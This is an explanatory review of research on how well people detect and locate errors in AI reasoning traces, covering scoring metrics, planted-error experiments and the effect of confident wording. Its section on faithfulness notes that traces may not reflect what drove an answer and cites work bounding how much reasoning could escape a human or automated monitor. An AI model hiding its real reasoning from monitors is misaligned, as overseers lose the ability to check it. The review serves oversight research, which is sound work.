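# Whether people can find the errors in long AI reasoning traces

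## Reasoning traces, errors and how error finding is scored

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers. It generates the working the same way it generates the answer, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. This working is the reasoning trace, or trace for short, whether a reader sees it raw or as a summary. Researchers also call it a chain of thought.

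Mathematicians now verify proofs produced by models, programmers review model-written code, and safety researchers read reasoning traces for signs of misbehaviour. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) presents a collection of model-written mathematics solutions in which experts marked the errors. The paper connects error finding to scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems whose abilities approach or pass those of people. If readers often miss a wrong step in a long text, being able to read the trace is a weaker safeguard than it looks. The measured rate of missed errors depends partly on what counts as an error and how experimenters score the answers.

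### What a trace contains

*Thinking*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, describes a model that restates the question, tries approaches, checks intermediate results and abandons paths that fail. A raw trace therefore looks more like scratch paper than a solution. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, sorted the pieces of 1,260 traces by function. The traces came from five models, three of them reasoning models, and contained inferences, plans, recalled facts, restatements, assumptions made for the sake of argument, and remarks on how the work was going. Language models did the labelling, using a scheme that four of the authors had first tried by hand on 31 other traces. The reasoning models checked a recent step about 19 times per trace and went back over a completed answer about 6 times. In one chemistry trace, the model put the mass of an ethoxy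 group at 31, wrote "Wait", recalculated, and got the correct value, 45.

Reasoning traces vary widely in length. *TRACE* (2026) gives a mean of 503 tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b on one set of tasks and 3,903 tokens, or 197 sentences, for DeepSeek-R1 on another. OpenAI's guide for developers, *Reasoning models*, gives a range of a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. For stronger models, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured about 27,000 output tokens per task for GPT-6 Astra and 78,000 for Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, both at maximum effort. These figures are only a rough guide to trace length because they include the answers and are averaged over a mixed set of tasks. At three-quarters of an English word per token, a common rule of thumb, 27,000 tokens is about 20,000 words. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports tests with an even higher limit, a context window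 of 384,000 tokens in the model's most intensive mode. The context window holds the question and everything the model writes.

Judging a reasoning trace piece by piece requires dividing it into numbered units, called steps. No natural unit exists, so a statement that readers found the wrong step "out of 40" means little without the rule used to divide the trace. Zheng and colleagues first used the blank lines that models leave between paragraphs, but some solutions had a break after every half-thought while others put several inferences in one block. They then removed all the line breaks and had a language model insert new ones. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) treats every non-empty line as a segment. Lee and colleagues divided traces into sentences, and split a sentence further when its two halves did different jobs. By that measure, the model QwQ-32B averaged 456 steps on problems from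 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Even sentence counts can be unreliable. In *TRACE*, QwQ-32B wrote longer traces than DeepSeek-R1 on the same experiment, 5,199 tokens against 3,903, but was counted as writing only 40 sentences against 197.

### Raw trace, summary and finished proof

Most users of the leading commercial models never see a raw trace. According to its guide, OpenAI offers developers an optional summary but withholds the original tokens. Anthropic also has no setting that returns the raw text. A different model writes the summary, and recent Claude models return no reasoning text unless the developer asks for it. Raw traces are easier to see in models with downloadable weights. *What Is Reasoning*, a post on a developer's blog, shows how gpt-oss writes its reasoning into a channel separate from the final answer, where anyone running the model can read it. Lee and colleagues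 therefore used open-weight models, and they caution that closed models might behave differently.

Finding mistakes in a summary of a reasoning trace is a different task from finding them in the trace itself. Readers cannot find a mistake that the summary leaves out, and the summarizer may have introduced a mistake they do find.

A finished proof differs from these texts because its writer has removed the dead ends and every remaining line is supposed to hold. All these kinds of text appeared in one case in May 2026, when OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The company published a proof that outside mathematicians had checked and, separately, an abridged chain of thought. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* reports that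 the model had produced hundreds of pages and that no outside expert saw the original output. Smithsonian Magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* adds that mathematicians had rewritten the published proof. The outside check is evidence about how well experts check a proof, but not much evidence about whether they could have found an error in the hundreds of pages.

The same caution applies to two collections of expert-labelled steps. Solutions in ProcessBench average between 5 and 9 steps, depending on problem difficulty. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used much stronger models and olympiad problems, but it asked the models for exam-style proofs, and the 200 responses average about 9 steps. Both contain written-up solutions, which are a small fraction of the length of the longest traces.

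### Answer, detection, localization

In a short solution from ProcessBench, a model has to find a whole number *n* between 0 and 180 such that cos *n*° = cos 568°. The first two steps correctly use the fact that cosine repeats every 360° to get cos 208°. The third step uses cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is false because the two sides have opposite signs, and gets cos(−28°). The fourth step turns this into cos 28°, since cosine is an even function. The final answer is wrong, and should be 152.

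A reader with a calculator can judge the final answer without looking at the working, and can reject it because cos 568° is negative and cos 28° is positive. Detection means correctly saying that a flawed trace contains an error somewhere, and localization means naming the step where the error lies. Localization tests usually target the first error, which here is in the third step. Detection is the more forgiving test, because a reader who objects to the harmless second step still counts as having detected the flaw, and only a localization score shows that the reason was wrong.

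Solutions with a right answer but a faulty step are more common than solutions with a wrong answer but no faulty step. Zheng and colleagues set aside the solutions that ended in a wrong answer although experts had accepted every step, and these made up less than 1%. A wrong answer is therefore strong evidence of a wrong step, while a right answer is much weaker evidence of sound working. Experts found errors in 3.5% of the correctly answered solutions to grade-school problems (GSM8K), 18.8% of those to competition problems (MATH) and 51.8% of those to olympiad-level problems (Omni-MATH). The models behind these figures date from 2024 and earlier and were much weaker than today's, so the percentages are out of date. But a right answer still doesn't guarantee sound working, so anyone who relies on the argument as well as the answer has to read it.

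### When a step counts as wrong

Zheng and colleagues gave their experts a broad definition of error that covers miscalculation, invalid deduction, misunderstood concepts and incompleteness, meaning a missing condition or justification. Pandit and colleagues are strict about incompleteness and give no credit for "X follows from Y" where the solution has not established Y. That standard suits a proof, but a reader who applied it to scratch work would flag a great many lines, because scratch work is full of unjustified leaps that the model may fill in later.

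Self-correction makes errors even harder to score. In the ethoxy example, the model gives the group a false mass of 31 and replaces it a few lines later. One scorer might count this as the first error because it is the earliest false statement. Another might count only errors that remain uncorrected at the end, and a third only errors that the final answer depends on. The third rule would also exclude a mistake that the model never noticed, in an approach it later dropped. Such cases are common. By Lee and colleagues' automatic labelling, most wrong steps in reasoning models' traces never feed into the final answer. A reader who flags the 31 has correctly found an error under the first rule but raised a false alarm (a report of an error in a sound trace or step) under the other two.

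Some false statements are deliberate. In a proof by contradiction, the writer assumes the opposite of what they want to prove and derives a contradiction. Lee and colleagues counted 161 such patterns in their traces, and 2,514 in which the model supposed one possibility after another to rule them out. They argue that evaluators should treat what follows from such an assumption differently from an ordinary mistake.

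A propagated error is a later step that is wrong only because it builds on an earlier wrong one. The fourth step of the cosine solution, for example, is correct on its own but works on a wrong expression. Pandit and colleagues mark such steps as incorrect, as in a competition where the whole solution must be correct. Zheng and colleagues consider it debatable whether these steps count as errors and ask only for the first error, which is a large part of why the first error has become the standard target.

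None of this settles whether the trace records what actually drove the answer, a question researchers call faithfulness. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) describes the science of what these models are doing as far from settled, and two studies give reason to doubt that traces are faithful. Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* tests models without letting them write any working, to put a lower bound on how much reasoning could escape a human reader or an automated monitor. Lee and colleagues compared the logical links in the text with causal influence, which they measured by hiding an earlier step from the model and recording how much its predictions for a later step changed. For QwQ-32B on the AIME problems, this measure identified the logical links not much better than a rule that chose the nearest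 preceding steps. Faithfulness is separate from validity, because a model can write only valid steps but reach its answer by another route, or faithfully record a mistaken process. Error-finding studies test whether readers can judge validity.

### Scoring a reader

Suppose a reader checks 100 traces, 20 of which are flawed. The reader flags 14 of the 20 and identifies the faulty step in 11 of those. The reader also flags 8 of the 80 sound traces. Reference labels, which usually come from experts, determine which traces count as flawed and where the errors are.

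| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | flawed traces flagged ÷ all flawed traces | 14/20 = 70% |
| Localization rate | flawed traces with the first error correctly named ÷ all flawed traces | 11/20 = 55% |
| False-alarm rate | sound traces flagged ÷ all sound traces | 8/80 = 10% |
| Precision | flawed traces flagged ÷ all traces flagged | 14/22 = 64% |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of the accuracy on flawed traces and the accuracy on sound ones | (70% + 90%)/2 = 80% |
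| Balanced F1 | harmonic mean of the same two accuracies | 2 × 0.70 × 0.90/(0.70 + 0.90) ≈ 79% |

Plain accuracy would be 86%, since the reader judged 14 flawed and 72 sound traces correctly. But plain accuracy overrates readers who rarely flag errors. A reader who flagged nothing would still score 80%, because 80 of the 100 traces are sound. That reader would score 50% on balanced accuracy and zero on balanced F1, because a harmonic mean is zero when either of its parts is zero. Pandit and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.3-70B accepted almost everything as correct when its task was to find the first error. Its balanced accuracy was 49.4%, about chance level, and its balanced F1 was 2.5%.

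Precision measures how far to trust a flag, but it changes with the share of flawed items even when the reader does not. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, precision would fall to 27% if only 5 traces in 100 were flawed. It would be 96% on the Omni-MATH part of ProcessBench, where 759 of 1,000 solutions contain an error. Precision figures from test collections do not carry over to ordinary use, where flawed items tend to be much rarer.

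Localization scores are easy to misread without knowing the denominator and the number of steps in each trace. Some studies might divide by only the flawed traces that the reader flagged instead of by all flawed traces, which raises a score from 11/20 (55%) to 11/14 (79%). Someone who picks a step at random is right one time in nine in a nine-step solution, but only about one time in 456 in a trace divided as finely as those of Lee and colleagues.

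The name "F1" is also used for two different scores. Ordinary F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and the detection rate, which is 67% in this example. ProcessBench uses the name for a balanced score, and Pandit and colleagues introduced the term "balanced F1" to prevent confusion. (They call a correct item "positive", so their true negative rate is the detection rate.) *Attention-Graph Curvature for the Verification of Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) explains that ProcessBench also gives credit for a flawed solution only if the first step flagged is the true first error. Under that rule, the same judgements give the reader in the example an accuracy of 55% instead of 70% on flawed traces, and the balanced score drops from 79% to 68%.

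## Experiments with errors planted in short solutions

A researcher who puts an error in one step of a correct solution knows which step is wrong, and can mark a reader's answer without asking experts to agree on what went wrong. Two experiments published in 2026 planted errors this way and asked people to name the faulty step. The texts were very short, with four to seven steps in one experiment and about four in the other. A larger experiment, with 800 people, dealt with moral reasoning.

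### School mathematics with nine kinds of error

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether a better display would help people check a model's reasoning. They recruited 129 undergraduates at two US universities and excluded four whose completion times were unusually short or long. All the participants had taken at least one mathematics course beyond high school, and the problems came from GSM8K, the grade-school collection also used in ProcessBench, so the mathematics was well within their ability.

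Each person used one of four displays, chosen at random, and judged ten solutions with no time limit. They marked each solution correct or incorrect, and typed the number of the faulty step if they thought there was one. They could move back and forth within a solution but could not change a verdict after submitting it.

One sample problem is to find the area in square feet of a bathroom floor that is 10 six-inch tiles wide and 20 long. The width is 60 inches, or 5 feet, and the length is 120 inches, or 10 feet, so the area is 50 square feet. The plain display showed this working as ordinary text. A second display (iCoT) split it into blocks with coloured variables, a third (iPoT) turned it into something like a computer program with a running list of values, and a fourth (iGraph) drew it as a diagram with each quantity linked to the ones it came from. A language model produced all four from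 the same marked-up solution, so that the reasoning stayed the same.

The nine error types come from *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning of Large Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which used GPT-4 to rewrite correct solutions so that one step contained one error of a given type. In the tile problem, multiplying 10 by 6 to get 50 would be a calculation error, and dividing inches by 10 would be a unit-conversion error. Adding 5 and 10 instead of multiplying them would be an operator error, and copying the tile size as 8 inches would be a context-value error. The other five types are miscounting, using a formula where it does not apply, inventing a fact that contradicts the question, contradicting an earlier step, and leaving out a necessary step. Each participant in the display experiment saw one example of every type, plus one correct solution.

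| Display | Correct verdicts | Faulty step named | Mean time per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 s |
| Coloured blocks (iCoT) | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 s |
| Program (iPoT) | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 s |
| Diagram (iGraph) | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 s |

The verdict scores are less impressive than they look, because nine of the ten solutions were flawed. Someone who marked every solution incorrect without reading it would score 90%, more than the average in any of the four groups. Localization is much harder to get right by guessing, because a person who picked steps at random in solutions of this length would be right between 14% and 25% of the time.

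The plain-text readers' average score still gives a rough estimate of how many errors they noticed. They gave an average of 7.35 correct verdicts out of ten, and at most one of those can have been for the sound solution. They therefore flagged between 6.35 and 7.35 of the nine flawed solutions, a detection rate of 71% to 82%. These college students had been told to look for mistakes and had unlimited time, yet they missed 18% to 29% of the errors in grade-school arithmetic. Their false-alarm rate can't be calculated because the overall score doesn't separate out verdicts on sound solutions, of which the group of about 31 people judged only about 31.

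Readers had to name a step only if they called a solution incorrect, so the 66.1% localization figure could be a share of all flawed solutions or only of those they flagged. If it covers only flagged solutions, plain-text readers named the right step in only 47% to 54% of all flawed solutions.

Zhou and colleagues report the same result, H(3) = 13.12 with p = 0.004, for accuracy, localization and time. H comes from the Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several groups differ, and three sets of measurements would hardly ever produce the same value to two decimal places. At least two of the three are probably copying errors. The follow-up comparisons between plain text and each interactive display have their own values, and the interactive displays did better in all of them for accuracy and localization. The evidence is strongest for localization with the diagram (p < 0.001), while the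 differences for the coloured blocks are only just significant (p = 0.047 for accuracy, 0.045 for localization). No two displays differed significantly in time, so the seven seconds that diagram readers saved may be due to chance.

It is also unclear which feature of the interactive displays helped, because all three put the problem next to the solution, summarized the given quantities, coloured the variables and revealed the steps one at a time. If the summary lists six-inch tiles, a reader can easily catch a step that uses eight-inch ones, and the same summary above plain text might have helped as much as the diagram.

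The appendix breaks accuracy down by error type, and the displays did not differ significantly for any of the nine types. This is weak evidence that the best display is the same for every type. Each participant saw only one example of each type, so each comparison uses about 31 verdicts per display, too few to reliably detect even the 12-point gap between plain text and the diagram in the overall scores.

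### One problem in six formats

Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, varied the form of the reasoning by prompting GPT-5 in six ways. In the plain version, they told the model to think step by step. Least-to-Most splits the problem into smaller questions and answers them in order, and Plan-and-Solve writes a plan before carrying it out. Buffer of Thoughts looks up a general template for the type of problem and fills it in. Self-consistency samples five solutions and takes the most common answer. In standard I/O, they asked the model for the answer directly. In every format, participants read written-up solutions, not GPT-5's raw trace.

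The problems covered school arithmetic, factual questions from the HotPotQA collection that require combining several passages, and logic and symbol puzzles. The researchers kept only the 27 of 140 problems that GPT-5 answered correctly in all six formats, which probably favoured the easier ones. Solutions to the 27 averaged 3.8 steps. For the error-finding task, the researchers made 42 flawed versions of the solutions to nine of the problems, each with one wrong calculation or one false premise, and checked every version by hand.

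Of the 64 people who started the study, 50 completed it on time. They came from courses that the principal investigator taught at Oregon State University. Each person saw three problems: one for finding errors, one for questions about the structure of the reasoning and one for questions about trust. The error-finding problem appeared in all six formats in random order, and only some versions contained errors. For each version, participants picked the step they thought was wrong or chose "No error" or "I cannot determine".

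Lim and colleagues calculate localization only over people who named a step, which excludes anyone who missed the error or could not place it. The table gives their figure and a stricter one, which uses the raw counts in their appendix to calculate localization over all flawed versions.

| Format | Error noticed | Right step, of all flawed | Right step, as published | False alarms | Preferred overall |
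|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain step-by-step | 22/24 (92%) | 21/24 (88%) | 21/22 (95.5%) | 2/26 (7.7%) | 22% |
| Least-to-Most | 24/26 (92%) | 19/26 (73%) | 19/21 (90.5%) | 5/24 (20.8%) | 22% |
| Self-consistency | 43/46 (93%) | 30/46 (65%) | 30/41 (73.2%) | 13/104 (12.5%) | 0% |
| Standard I/O | 25/26 (96%) | 15/26 (58%) | 15/25 (60.0%) | 3/24 (12.5%) | 6% |
| Plan-and-Solve | 23/24 (96%) | 12/24 (50%) | 12/21 (57.1%) | 5/26 (19.2%) | 26% |
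| Buffer of Thoughts | 26/27 (96%) | 12/27 (44%) | 12/23 (52.2%) | 4/23 (17.4%) | 14% |

(The remaining 10% saw no difference between the formats. Participants answered three times each for self-consistency, which is why its counts are larger. An answer of "I cannot determine" counts as noticing an error in a flawed version and as a false alarm in a sound one.)

Readers noticed more than 90% of the errors in every format, but how often they located the error varied widely between formats. Readers of Plan-and-Solve almost always knew something was wrong but named the right step only half the time. Even readers who found the right step often misidentified the problem. Across the six formats, 43 of the 109 who picked the planted step also chose the right type of error from a list. For Plan-and-Solve, none of the 12 did. Some of this may come from overlapping options on the list, but it suggests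 that some readers found the right step without understanding what was wrong with it.

More people preferred Plan-and-Solve than any other format, and Lim and colleagues emphasize that this preference did not match performance. The mismatch is plausible, but the margin is small, with 13 people choosing Plan-and-Solve and 11 each choosing plain text and Least-to-Most. A more specific question shows the mismatch better. When asked which format made it easiest to see where the reasoning went wrong, 13 people chose Least-to-Most and 10 chose plain text, although people did better with plain text. In the trust questions, readers rated plain text the easiest to understand and the format they would rely on most. They were least inclined to verify Plan-and-Solve before using it, though the differences were small compared with the spread of answers. People do not always do badly with a format they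 like. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the diagram came first for both performance and satisfaction.

The questions about structure asked participants which step was most important for reaching the answer and which introduced an important supporting fact or rule. The study measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Across the formats, alpha ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 for the most important step and from 0.05 to 0.48 for the supporting step. For plain text, the values were 0.30 and 0.07. The wording of the questions may partly explain the disagreement, since the step that "most directly leads to" an answer could be the last line or the key idea. Still, these solutions had only about four steps. If readers can't agree on which of four steps matters most, they will focus on different parts of a long trace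 when told to concentrate on the important ones.

### How much weight the format comparison can bear

Most of the cells in the table hold about 25 responses. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% for plain text and 20.8% for Least-to-Most come from two and five people, and Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts, gives p ≈ 0.24 for the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the plain-text rate runs from about 2% to 24%, which includes the rates of all six formats. The evidence for a localization gap between plain text and Plan-and-Solve is stronger. Across all flawed versions, the counts are 21 out of 24 and 12 out of 24, which gives p ≈ 0.01 without correcting for the fifteen possible pairs of formats.

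The subject matter of the flawed versions also differs between formats. Lim and colleagues could plant clean errors in the factual questions only for Least-to-Most and Buffer of Thoughts, so the flawed versions in the other four formats all came from arithmetic and logic. Some of the difference between Least-to-Most and plain text could therefore come from the kinds of problem used.

Showing readers the same problem more than once is a more serious difficulty. Someone who reads a sound version first knows the right answer, and probably the right intermediate values, when they reach the flawed version. They can find the error by comparing the two, without following the argument. Random ordering spreads this advantage across the formats but doesn't remove it. The results for standard I/O fit this explanation, because readers noticed the error 25 times out of 26 even though that format asks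 for a direct answer and offers little reasoning to check. They may have solved the problem themselves or remembered the answer from another version. In either case, the detection rate is weak evidence of how well people follow written reasoning.

### Why the plain-text scores differ

Readers of plain text named the right step 66.1% of the time in one experiment and 95.5% in the other. The 95.5% covers only the flawed solutions that readers flagged. Counting the errors they missed lowers it to 87.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 96%. If the 66.1% is also a share of all flawed solutions, it lies just below that interval. If it is a share of flagged solutions only, it should be compared with the 95.5%, and the gap stays wide.

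The design probably explains much of the rest. Zhou and colleagues gave each person ten solutions in a single format, with no other version of the same solution to compare. Their solutions were also somewhat longer, so people had more steps they could mistake for the error.

The errors were also harder to locate, because a missing step, unlike a wrong calculation, isn't on any line. For example, the sample text for the tile problem on the project's website, presumably shortened for display, calculates a width of 5 feet and then multiplies 5 feet by 10 feet without having calculated the length. A strict reader could call this a missing step and would then have to decide whether the gap belongs to the step before it or the step after it. Lim and colleagues avoided this problem by planting only wrong calculations and false premises.

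Some of the reference labels may also have been wrong. When three evaluators checked 180 of the altered solutions made by Li and colleagues, 92.5% met the specification exactly. At that rate, about half the participants who saw nine flawed solutions would have seen at least one that did not contain exactly the intended error. Such a mismatch would not always put the label on the wrong step, but when it did, a reader's correct answer would be marked wrong. The 42 versions in the six-format study were few enough to check individually.

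The proportion of flawed solutions could also have affected people's answers. A student who expected about half to be wrong might have started to doubt their objections after calling six in a row incorrect. In the six-format study, roughly half the versions were flawed. Neither experiment varied the proportion, so the size of any effect is unknown.

The 66% is a better guide than the 95.5% to how well an ordinary reader checks a single unfamiliar solution, because it comes from about 280 judgements of flawed solutions rather than 24, and from people who had no correct version to compare them with. But those people were students checking a few lines of grade-school mathematics.

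### From planted errors to a model's own

Planted errors are good for comparing conditions because the same error can appear in two displays. Any difference in how often people find it then comes from the display or the readers. Planted errors can also show that people miss mistakes in material they understand. The undergraduates in the display experiment could presumably have solved nearly all of the problems themselves, so a lack of mathematical knowledge is not a good explanation for the errors they missed.

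The rates themselves are much harder to carry over to real traces. Models tend to make mistakes where a problem is difficult, which is also where a reader is most likely to struggle. A planted error can land in an easy step of an easy problem, in an otherwise correct solution. If the rest of the solution keeps the original values, the altered line also contradicts the lines around it, and a reader can notice this without knowing which line is right. A model's own mistake may carry through all the later steps, so that they are consistent with it. But models sometimes make glaring mistakes that no experimenter would bother to plant, so scores on planted errors are not a strict upper limit on how well readers find real ones.

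Planted errors also differ from most natural ones in their effect on the answer. In Lim and colleagues' experiment, 148 of the 153 participants who named a step in a flawed version said the error affected the final answer. In the reasoning-model traces labelled by Lee and colleagues, only 14.4% of wrong steps led to a wrong final answer, 79.6% had no connection to the final answer, and 6% fed into an answer that was still correct. Someone reading a real trace has to decide which of many false statements still matter. An experiment with one error per solution and no abandoned attempts doesn't require that decision, and it also leaves out self-correction.

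As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have measured how often people detect or locate a model's own errors in full-length reasoning traces. The closest study is *When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026), which presents a tool for inspecting traces of dozens to more than a hundred steps. The tool automatically flags suspicious steps and draws the links between premises and conclusions. The researchers evaluated its error detection separately and interviewed 16 people about using it. The interviews indicated that the tool helped people understand traces and find errors, but they are much weaker evidence than a count of errors found with and without it.

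Before building the tool, Chen and colleagues surveyed nine experienced users of reasoning models. Each tried to understand an example trace with errors, identify the wrong steps and work out their causes. Some began with the initial plan, others went to key assumptions or results, and one looked for mistakes where the model repeated itself. The model had branched and revised its own statements, and four participants said they could not connect its premises to its conclusions. Several complained about the length and the lack of a summary, and some turned to web searches or their own knowledge to check individual claims. Nine volunteers aged 21 to 31 are too few to show how common these problems are, but a clean four-step solution barely tests whether readers can keep track of which statement supports which.

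## How confident wording and the kind of error affect detection

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) varied both the tone of model-written reasoning and the kind of error in it. They paid 800 people in the United States, recruited through the crowd-work site Amazon Mechanical Turk, to judge one piece of reasoning each. The subject was everyday morality, so the results don't carry over directly to mathematics. The experiments on school mathematics did not vary the tone of the solutions and had too few readers to compare kinds of error.

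### One scenario and at most one flaw

Each participant saw an image, a short description of a situation, a chain of reasoning about it and a verdict such as "Morally wrong". The scenarios came from MORALISE, a collection that labels each situation with the majority human judgement. GPT-4 wrote chains of sound reasoning, some leading to the majority verdict and some to the opposite one, and the researchers checked all of them for gaps, contradictions and unsupported details.

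To plant an error, the researchers had a model pick out a sentence that the verdict depended on. For an omission, they deleted the sentence and edited the surrounding text to hide the gap. For a contradiction, they rewrote the sentence to conflict with an earlier statement. For an invention, they added a plausible detail that appeared in neither the image nor the description.

Participants answered yes or no to the question "Does the reasoning contain a factual or logical error?" They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how willing they would be to trust the system to make similar judgements without human review. Half of them finished within 6.8 minutes, so the chains were much shorter than a full reasoning trace. Participants did not have to name the faulty step, so the experiment measured detection but not localization.

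Readers reported an error in 39.4% of the chains with an omission, 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invention. They also reported one in 15.5% of the sound chains. A reader who objects freely will catch more real errors as well as raising more false alarms, so the detection rates alone don't show how well people told flawed chains from sound ones. A measure called d′ ("d-prime") separates that ability from the readiness to object:

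d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(*p*) is the normal score of *p*, the value below which a share *p* of a standard normal distribution falls. For omissions, d′ is −0.27 − (−1.02) = 0.75. It is about 1.5 for contradictions and about 1.4 for inventions. A d′ of zero would mean that readers could not tell flawed chains from sound ones. Under the usual assumptions, someone shown a sound chain next to one with an omission would pick out the flawed one about 70% of the time, or about 86% of the time if the error were a contradiction. These figures describe the group as a whole, because each person judged only one chain.

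### Agreement with the verdict

Readers reported far more errors when the verdict went against the majority judgement. The table shows the rates and d′ for each verdict.

| Reasoning | Error reported, correct verdict | d′ | Error reported, incorrect verdict | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 4% | – | 27% | – |
| Omission | 31% | 1.25 | 48% | 0.56 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 1.88 | 82% | 1.53 |
| Invention | 51% | 1.78 | 78% | 1.39 |

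Park and colleagues conclude that people who agree with an outcome examine the reasoning less. Across all participants, agreement correlated with trust (+0.82), and both correlated negatively with the number of errors reported (−0.29 for agreement and −0.45 for trust). These correlations can't establish which caused which, since noticing an error is a good reason to agree less. But the researchers assigned the verdicts at random, so the verdict itself must have changed how often people objected.

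The d′ values suggest that an incorrect verdict mostly made readers more willing to object. They flagged more of everything, including sound reasoning, and were no better, perhaps worse, at telling flawed reasoning from sound. The comparison is rough because the 4% is only about four people. If the true rate were 10%, the d′ for omissions with a correct verdict would drop from 1.25 to 0.79, still above the 0.56 for an incorrect verdict.

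Some of the false alarms may also have been reasonable. A person who thinks a moral conclusion is wrong has reason to suspect one of the premises, even in a chain that the researchers count as sound. Inferring an error from the conclusion is much safer in mathematics, where a wrong answer nearly always means a wrong step.

The raw rates are still discouraging for a reader whose model has given a plausible answer. When the verdict was correct, 69% of readers missed the omission. The researchers counted 42% who missed it and also rated their agreement or trust at 5 or more, compared with 11% for contradictions and 9% for inventions. They give a 95% interval of 36% to 48% for the 42%, but a sample of about 100 readers implies a wider one, roughly 33% to 52%.

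### Confident and hedged wording

GPT-4 also rewrote the chains in three tones without changing their content. Confident versions had words like "definitely" and "obvious", hedged versions had "might" and "perhaps", and neutral versions had "likely" and "suggests". The versions differed in length by an average of 1.5 tokens.

| Tone | Error reported, correct verdict | Error reported, incorrect verdict |
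|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 38.3% | 62.3% |
| Confident | 31.2% | 52.0% |
| Hedged | 36.4% | 61.5% |

Confident wording multiplied the odds that a reader would report an error by about 0.61 (a coefficient of −0.49 in a logistic regression that allowed for some scenarios being harder than others). A reader with a 50% chance of reporting one would drop to about 38%. Hedging made almost no difference compared with neutral wording. Confident wording also didn't make people agree with the verdict more or trust the system more. When the verdict was correct, average trust was 3.54 for confident chains and 3.58 for neutral ones.

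It is less clear that confident wording made people worse at finding errors. The percentages in the table match the average over all four kinds of chain, including chains without errors, so part of the drop could come from fewer false alarms. Separating the two effects would require a false-alarm rate for each tone. Park and colleagues report the largest effect for omissions, a drop of up to 10 points, but dividing 800 people by tone, error and verdict leaves only about 33 in each group.

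Readers of model output probably see confident wording more often than hedging. In the first version of the study, the researchers found markers of certainty in 23% to 36% of outputs from six vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and hedges in 4% to 9%. All six models are now several generations old.

### Why omissions were hardest to detect

An omission does not put a false statement in the text. A reader who knows the missing premise may supply it without noticing, and Park and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may have found the missing sentence too obvious to need stating. The question's wording may also have lowered the detection rate, because many people would not call a gap a "factual or logical error" even if they had seen it.

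The researchers also tested a model on the same chains, and the results support this second explanation. They used three prompts: the question they had asked people, definitions of the three error types, and an instruction to look for a missing premise. The last column gives the d′ for omissions, calculated from their rates.

| Prompt | False alarms | Omissions | Contradictions | Inventions | d′, omissions |
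|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same question as people | 20% | 31% | 75% | 82% | 0.35 |
| Definitions of the error types | 20% | 79% | 98% | 99% | 1.65 |
| Look for a missing premise | 50% | 90% | 82% | 80% | 1.28 |

Omissions were again the hardest errors to detect when the model was asked the same general question as people, and it did slightly worse on them than people had. Giving the model definitions raised its detection of omissions by 48 points without increasing false alarms. When told to look for a missing premise, it caught still more omissions but also objected to half of the sound chains, and its d′ fell. The researchers treat the results from the general question as a lower bound on what models can do.

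No one has run the same comparison on people, so it is unknown how much a definition would help them. The comparison would take little effort and seems worth running, because the 39.4% may partly reflect what readers thought they were supposed to report. A reader also has to know which kind of error to ask about, and someone checking an unfamiliar trace often doesn't.

Omissions may also be common in practice. In the first version of the study, a model judge found them in 36% to 42% of the closed models' reasoning chains, more often than the other two types. However, the judge's detection rate can move from 31% to 90% depending on the prompt, so the exact percentages are unreliable, and the chains again dealt with moral scenarios.

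### Fluency and the Moses illusion

Processing fluency, the ease with which a person takes something in, is an older psychological explanation for why people accept text without checking it. People seem to treat that ease as a sign of truth. In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth*, Reber and Schwarz (1999) showed 229 undergraduates 32 statements of the form "City A is in Country B", in colours that were either easy or somewhat harder to read on a white background. The students judged the easily read statements true more often, though the effect was small, at around 0.13 standard deviations.

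People also overlook false details in sentences about things they know. In the Moses illusion, most people who are asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. According to the leading explanation, described in *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions* (Song and Schwarz, 2008), readers first check whether the words roughly fit what they remember and look closely only if they don't. Moses fits well enough because, like Noah, he is an Old Testament figure who received commands from God connected with water. The illusion disappeared when experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon.

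The illusion has held up in many experiments, and Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, tabulates two decades of them. In the first, by Erickson and Mattson in 1981, people overlooked the wrong name 52.3% of the time. Later studies tested conditions closer to those of someone checking an argument:

- Telling people to put accuracy first lowered the rate of overlooked errors from 32.9% to 18.3%, in an experiment by van Jaarsveld and colleagues.
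- In French sentences used by Brédart and Modolo, people missed 9.2% of wrong words placed in an opening "It was ..." phrase, but 34.1% when the phrase emphasized some other word.
- Baker and Wagner asked people to underline false information in short paragraphs. They found 80% of it in main clauses and 69% in subordinate clauses.

The underlining task is the closest of these to localization. Its results suggest that a false claim is easier to miss when the sentence treats it as background, as in "since *f* is continuous, we can choose ...". But the paragraphs were short, and checking them required no mathematics.

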